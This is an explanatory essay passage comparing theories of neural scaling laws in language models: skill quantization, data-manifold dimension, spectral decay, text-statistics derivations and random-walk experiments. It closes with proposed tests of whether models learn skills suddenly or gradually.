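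Even the scaling exponent may not distinguish gradual learning of skills from sudden learning. In the single-factor version of Nam and colleagues' model, which has no initial plateau, the loss from skill $k$ after training time $T$ is proportional to $p_k e^{-cp_kT}$, where $p_k$ is the skill's use frequency and $c$ is a constant. If the frequencies are proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the total loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, as the quantization model predicts for skills that arrive suddenly. With $\alpha=0.5$, both totals halve each time training becomes eight times longer. If each sudden skill arrives at time $1/(cp_k)$, the gradual curve is about 11 percent lower throughout, but the curves would match if the sudden skills arrived somewhat earlier.

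### Finer approximation of a smooth function

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from a problem like drawing a temperature map. Suppose weather stations form a square grid, and the map fills in the gaps with straight-line interpolation. Halving the distance between stations requires four times as many stations. If temperature varies smoothly, this reduces the typical error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth.

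In $d$ dimensions, halving the spacing requires $2^d$ times as many points and still cuts the squared error to a sixteenth. The loss therefore falls as

$$L\propto N^{-4/d}$$

where $N$ is the number of points. In a neural network, Sharma and Kaplan take $N$ to be the number of parameters. They suppose that the network turns each text into a position in an internal space, that these positions occupy a region with $d$ dimensions (the data manifold), and that the right prediction varies smoothly with position. More parameters let the network divide the region more finely. Language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared error, but for small errors in the probabilities, the excess loss also grows with the square of the error.

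A single number, the manifold's dimension, explains why scaling is a power law and why it continues over such a large range. With 53 dimensions, doubling the resolution takes about nine quadrillion times as many parameters, so even a huge increase in size improves the resolution only modestly. The dimension also explains why different architectures have similar exponents on the same data, provided that they learn manifolds of similar dimension.

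Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on networks trained to imitate a network with random weights. They controlled the dimension by varying the imitated network's number of inputs from 2 to 19. The measured value of $4/\alpha$ grew linearly with the number of inputs and almost equalled the dimension they estimated from the imitators' internal activity.

The theory fits language much less closely. An exponent of 0.076 for model size implies 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension in GPT-type models was at least 90, which would imply an exponent of at most about 0.044. This doesn't contradict the theory, which allows exponents above $4/d$ if the function being learned has a simpler structure than a generic smooth function. But the theory then permits any exponent above about 0.044, so its prediction isn't a strong one.

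The dimension is also hard to measure when it is large. The method compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is at least 10 percent further away than the nearest for 39 percent of points in 10 dimensions, but for only about 0.02 percent in 90 dimensions.

For one kind of simpler function, the theory resembles one based on separate skills. If the loss splits into parts that depend on separate sets of dimensions, a network can learn each part independently, and the part with the most dimensions sets the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this in the imitation experiments. But each part still improves smoothly, so separability doesn't imply that the network learns any part suddenly.

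### Learning along a spectrum of directions

A related theory ranks the directions in which data vary. In photographs, for example, the overall brightness varies a lot from image to image, broad patterns of light and shade vary less, and fine textures less still. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, studied linear models in which the variance along the $i$-th direction is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If a model has captured the first $n$ directions, the remaining error is about

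$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, capturing four times as many directions halves the error. The number of directions the model can capture grows in proportion to the number of parameters or training examples, whichever limits it, so the loss exponent is $\alpha$ for both.

The quantization model has the same sum, with skills in place of directions. If every skill saves the same amount each time it is used, the loss that remains after a model has learned the $n$ most common skills is proportional to the combined frequency of the rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues note the parallel between their sum over quanta and earlier work by Blake Bordelon and others, which splits the error of such models into a sum over directions. Unlike a skill in the quantization model, a direction can be learned to any degree. Under plain gradient descent, a linear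 model's error along each direction declines exponentially, at a rate proportional to the data's variance along that direction.

The spectral theory is closely connected to the manifold theory. Bahri and colleagues argue that for smooth functions on a $d$-dimensional manifold, $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/d$. A higher-dimensional manifold has more directions of similar importance, so capturing one more direction removes a smaller share of the error.

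Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, examined where such a power law begins and ends. They generated data from a finite number of hidden features whose variances followed a power law, and passed the data through random nonlinear functions, as a simplified neural network would. These functions extended the power law to more features than the original data had. The loss then fell as a power law until the model or the dataset became larger than the number of hidden features. Beyond that point, scaling broke down and the loss could level off. Random data with equal variance in every direction produced no scaling law.

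The spectral theory therefore depends on a power law in the data, as the quantization model does. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) is part of the same line of work, in which the spectrum of the data or of the model's features sets the exponent.

The main doubt is whether results for linear models with fixed features apply to language models, which learn their features during training. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) calls the connection to language models unclear. A model that develops a new feature can improve in ways that a fixed spectrum doesn't describe, and the feature might appear suddenly.

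In principle, the exponents for data and model size could help distinguish the spectral theory, which predicts that they are equal, from the quantization model, which predicts a smaller one for data. But the Chinchilla results don't settle this question, just as they didn't clearly favour either independent quanta or the Domino model. When Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov fitted each model size separately, most of the data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Even equal exponents wouldn't rule out separate skills, because the Domino model predicts them too.

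### Predicting the exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. The first is how much a longer context helps. Let $H_n$ be the lowest possible average loss for a predictor that sees the previous $n$ tokens. They assume that it approaches its limit as

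$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The second property is the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart, which they assume falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A model can learn to use a correlation only if it stands out from chance correlations in the training text. In a text of $P$ tokens, chance correlations are typically proportional to $1/\sqrt P$ in size, so detecting a correlation half as strong takes four times as much text. The model therefore needs data proportional to $n^{2\beta}$ before it can use a token $n$ places back.

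Turning this around, the longest usable context grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within its reach, the loss is close to $H_n$ at that length, and

$$L(P)-H_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

They measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

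| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| $\beta$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Extra data needed to double the usable context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Fall in reducible loss when the usable context doubles | 20% | 17% |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The slopes of the loss curves were consistent with the predictions over most of the range tested. They also plotted a separate curve for each context length, and these curves nearly coincided after they rescaled the axes using only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Getting the curves to coincide is a more demanding test than matching one slope.

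This calculation uses no list of skills, and the exponent isn't fitted to the loss curve. That is an advantage over the quantization model, because nobody has precisely measured how often its skills occur in natural text. However, learning isn't uniformly gradual in this theory either, because each context length has its own threshold, below which more distant tokens don't help the model. Above the threshold, the excess loss shrinks as a power law, faster than the aggregate loss.

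The theory is also compatible with discrete skills. It predicts when a model can begin to use tokens 20 places back, but not what the model learns in order to use them, which could be one gradual adjustment or thousands of separate rules. Because every curve is an average over many tokens, the theory's agreement with the curves doesn't show how learning progresses on any single token.

The test has some limitations. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models because direct counting is impossible for long contexts, although other kinds of language model gave similar estimates. Their rescaling also treats the floor of the loss as zero. A substantial floor would make the estimate of $\gamma$ too small and also flatten the loss curve, so the prediction could still match the measurement without giving the true exponent. The usable contexts in these experiments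 were also only a few tens of tokens long, compared with more than 100,000 in current models.

### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, asked whether scaling laws require a power law in the data. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points with 53,292 random connections. Each point is a token and has an average of 13 neighbours. At every step, the walk moves to one of the current point's neighbours. The model has to learn which points are neighbours and that all of the current point's neighbours are equally likely to come next.

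These data contain no power law. Most points have similar numbers of neighbours, so the walk visits them about equally often, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially. The loss still followed a power law in both model size and amount of data, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75. Exponential curves fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data.

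So power-law scaling doesn't require power-law skill frequencies. Michaud and colleagues claim only that such frequencies are enough to produce it, and this experiment doesn't contradict that. Still, the result makes a power law in the loss weak evidence that skill frequencies follow one.

Ordinary counting may explain part of the result. Estimating a coin's bias from $D$ tosses gives an average squared error proportional to $1/D$, and the excess loss shrinks at the same rate. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls power laws with an exponent of 1 "trivial scaling". The transformers' loss fell more slowly than $1/D$ as data increased, so they learned less efficiently than a simple table of counts.

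Counting also shows how learning can be gradual even when a task consists of separate items. Each point's list of neighbours could be treated as a skill, and the walk uses these skills about equally often. If the model learned each skill all at once after a fixed number of examples, it would learn nearly all of them at a similar stage, and the aggregate loss would drop sharply. The power law suggests instead that the model's estimates for each point improve gradually. Plotting the loss for individual points would test this directly.

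Natural text involves the same kind of estimation. A model may have learned that either "tea" or "coffee" fits a sentence but still need many more examples to estimate how often each occurs.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on data that became progressively more like language. These averages are for models trained with the same short context and the same method of setting up the weights:

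| Training data | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from English word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The structure of the data therefore affects the exponents, even though the data doesn't need to follow a power law. The frequencies of English word pairs roughly follow one, which might explain the lower data exponent in the second row, but the English dataset also has far more tokens and connections than the random network.

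Their results for natural text were more robust than those for random networks, which depended on a careful search for good training settings. They also suggest that a power law could develop in a model's internal activity even if the data have none, in which case a version of the spectral theory might still apply.

The same paper's results complicate earlier comparisons with theory. Michaud and colleagues fitted the Pythia losses without a loss floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that including one nearly doubles the exponent. With an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.083, halving the reducible loss would take a model about 76 times larger rather than four thousand times larger. The predicted slope for the sizes of skill clusters would be −1.16, closer to the measured −1.24. If the exponent behind the manifold theory's language prediction also doubled, the predicted dimension would fall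 from 53 to about 26, even further below the measured 90. But fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers to six models leaves the exponent quite uncertain.

### Whether a smooth process is simpler

Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler account, and counting parameters illustrates this. A power law with a floor describes a token's gradual loss curve with three parameters. A staircase with five steps needs eleven (the starting loss, plus a time and a size for each step). If the steps are too small or too close together to see, the extra parameters don't improve the description of that token's curve.

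Michaud and colleagues gave two other reasons to doubt the quantization model. Larger models might learn in a completely different way, instead of adding quanta to those a smaller model has. Larger networks also learn more from the same data in practice, whereas in the quantization model, size and data limit the number of quanta independently.

The case for discrete skills is that the smooth theories are simple partly because they describe only averages. They would need additional assumptions to explain why induction heads produce a bump in the loss curve, or why some tokens' losses change suddenly at the same stage in runs with different random seeds. Toy tasks also show that learning can be sudden when components are useful only together, and induction heads show that language models contain at least some such components. Sudden jumps in test scores are weaker evidence because the choice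 of metric can create them.

This is a good argument that language models learn some things suddenly, but it doesn't show that they learn everything that way. The 2026 studies of token-level loss disagree about how common sudden learning is.

The two kinds of theory may also be more similar than their names suggest. In the product model, how suddenly a skill is learned depends on its starting strength. The same power-law list of skills could include some that are learned suddenly and others that are learned gradually, and the aggregate loss would still look smooth.

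### Observations that could separate the accounts

One difference between exponential decline and the product model is how much a language model learns from its first few encounters with something. Suppose the loss on a rare fact eventually falls by 2 bits. If it declines exponentially, the language model makes about 7% of that improvement (0.13 bits) in the first tenth of the time it takes to gain 1 bit. In the product model with a starting strength of one millionth, less than 0.001% of the improvement has happened a tenth of the way to the midpoint.

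A gain of 0.13 bits is too small to see reliably on one token, but an average over thousands of facts would show it. Those facts would have to be equally common and equally difficult, because otherwise a few easy facts that the model learned suddenly could produce the same early gain.

Researchers could test whether a model learns facts suddenly or gradually by inserting invented facts into ordinary training text, each the same number of times and in the same form. If the model learns each fact suddenly after a certain number of examples, the average loss on these facts should stay flat and then drop sharply. If learning is gradual, the average should start falling immediately. A sharp drop would suggest sudden learning, but a gradual decline would not rule it out, because chance could make the model learn similar facts at different times. Researchers would then have to examine the loss curve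 for each fact, using frequent checkpoints and several runs.

Removing parts of a trained model would test the proposed cause of sudden learning. Suppose four components together reduce the loss on a group of tokens by 2 bits. If every component is essential, removing any one of them raises the loss by the full 2 bits, so the four separate increases add up to 8 bits. If each contributes independently, the increases add up to only 2 bits. If the components are redundant, the total is below 2 bits, because the others can make up for whichever one is missing.
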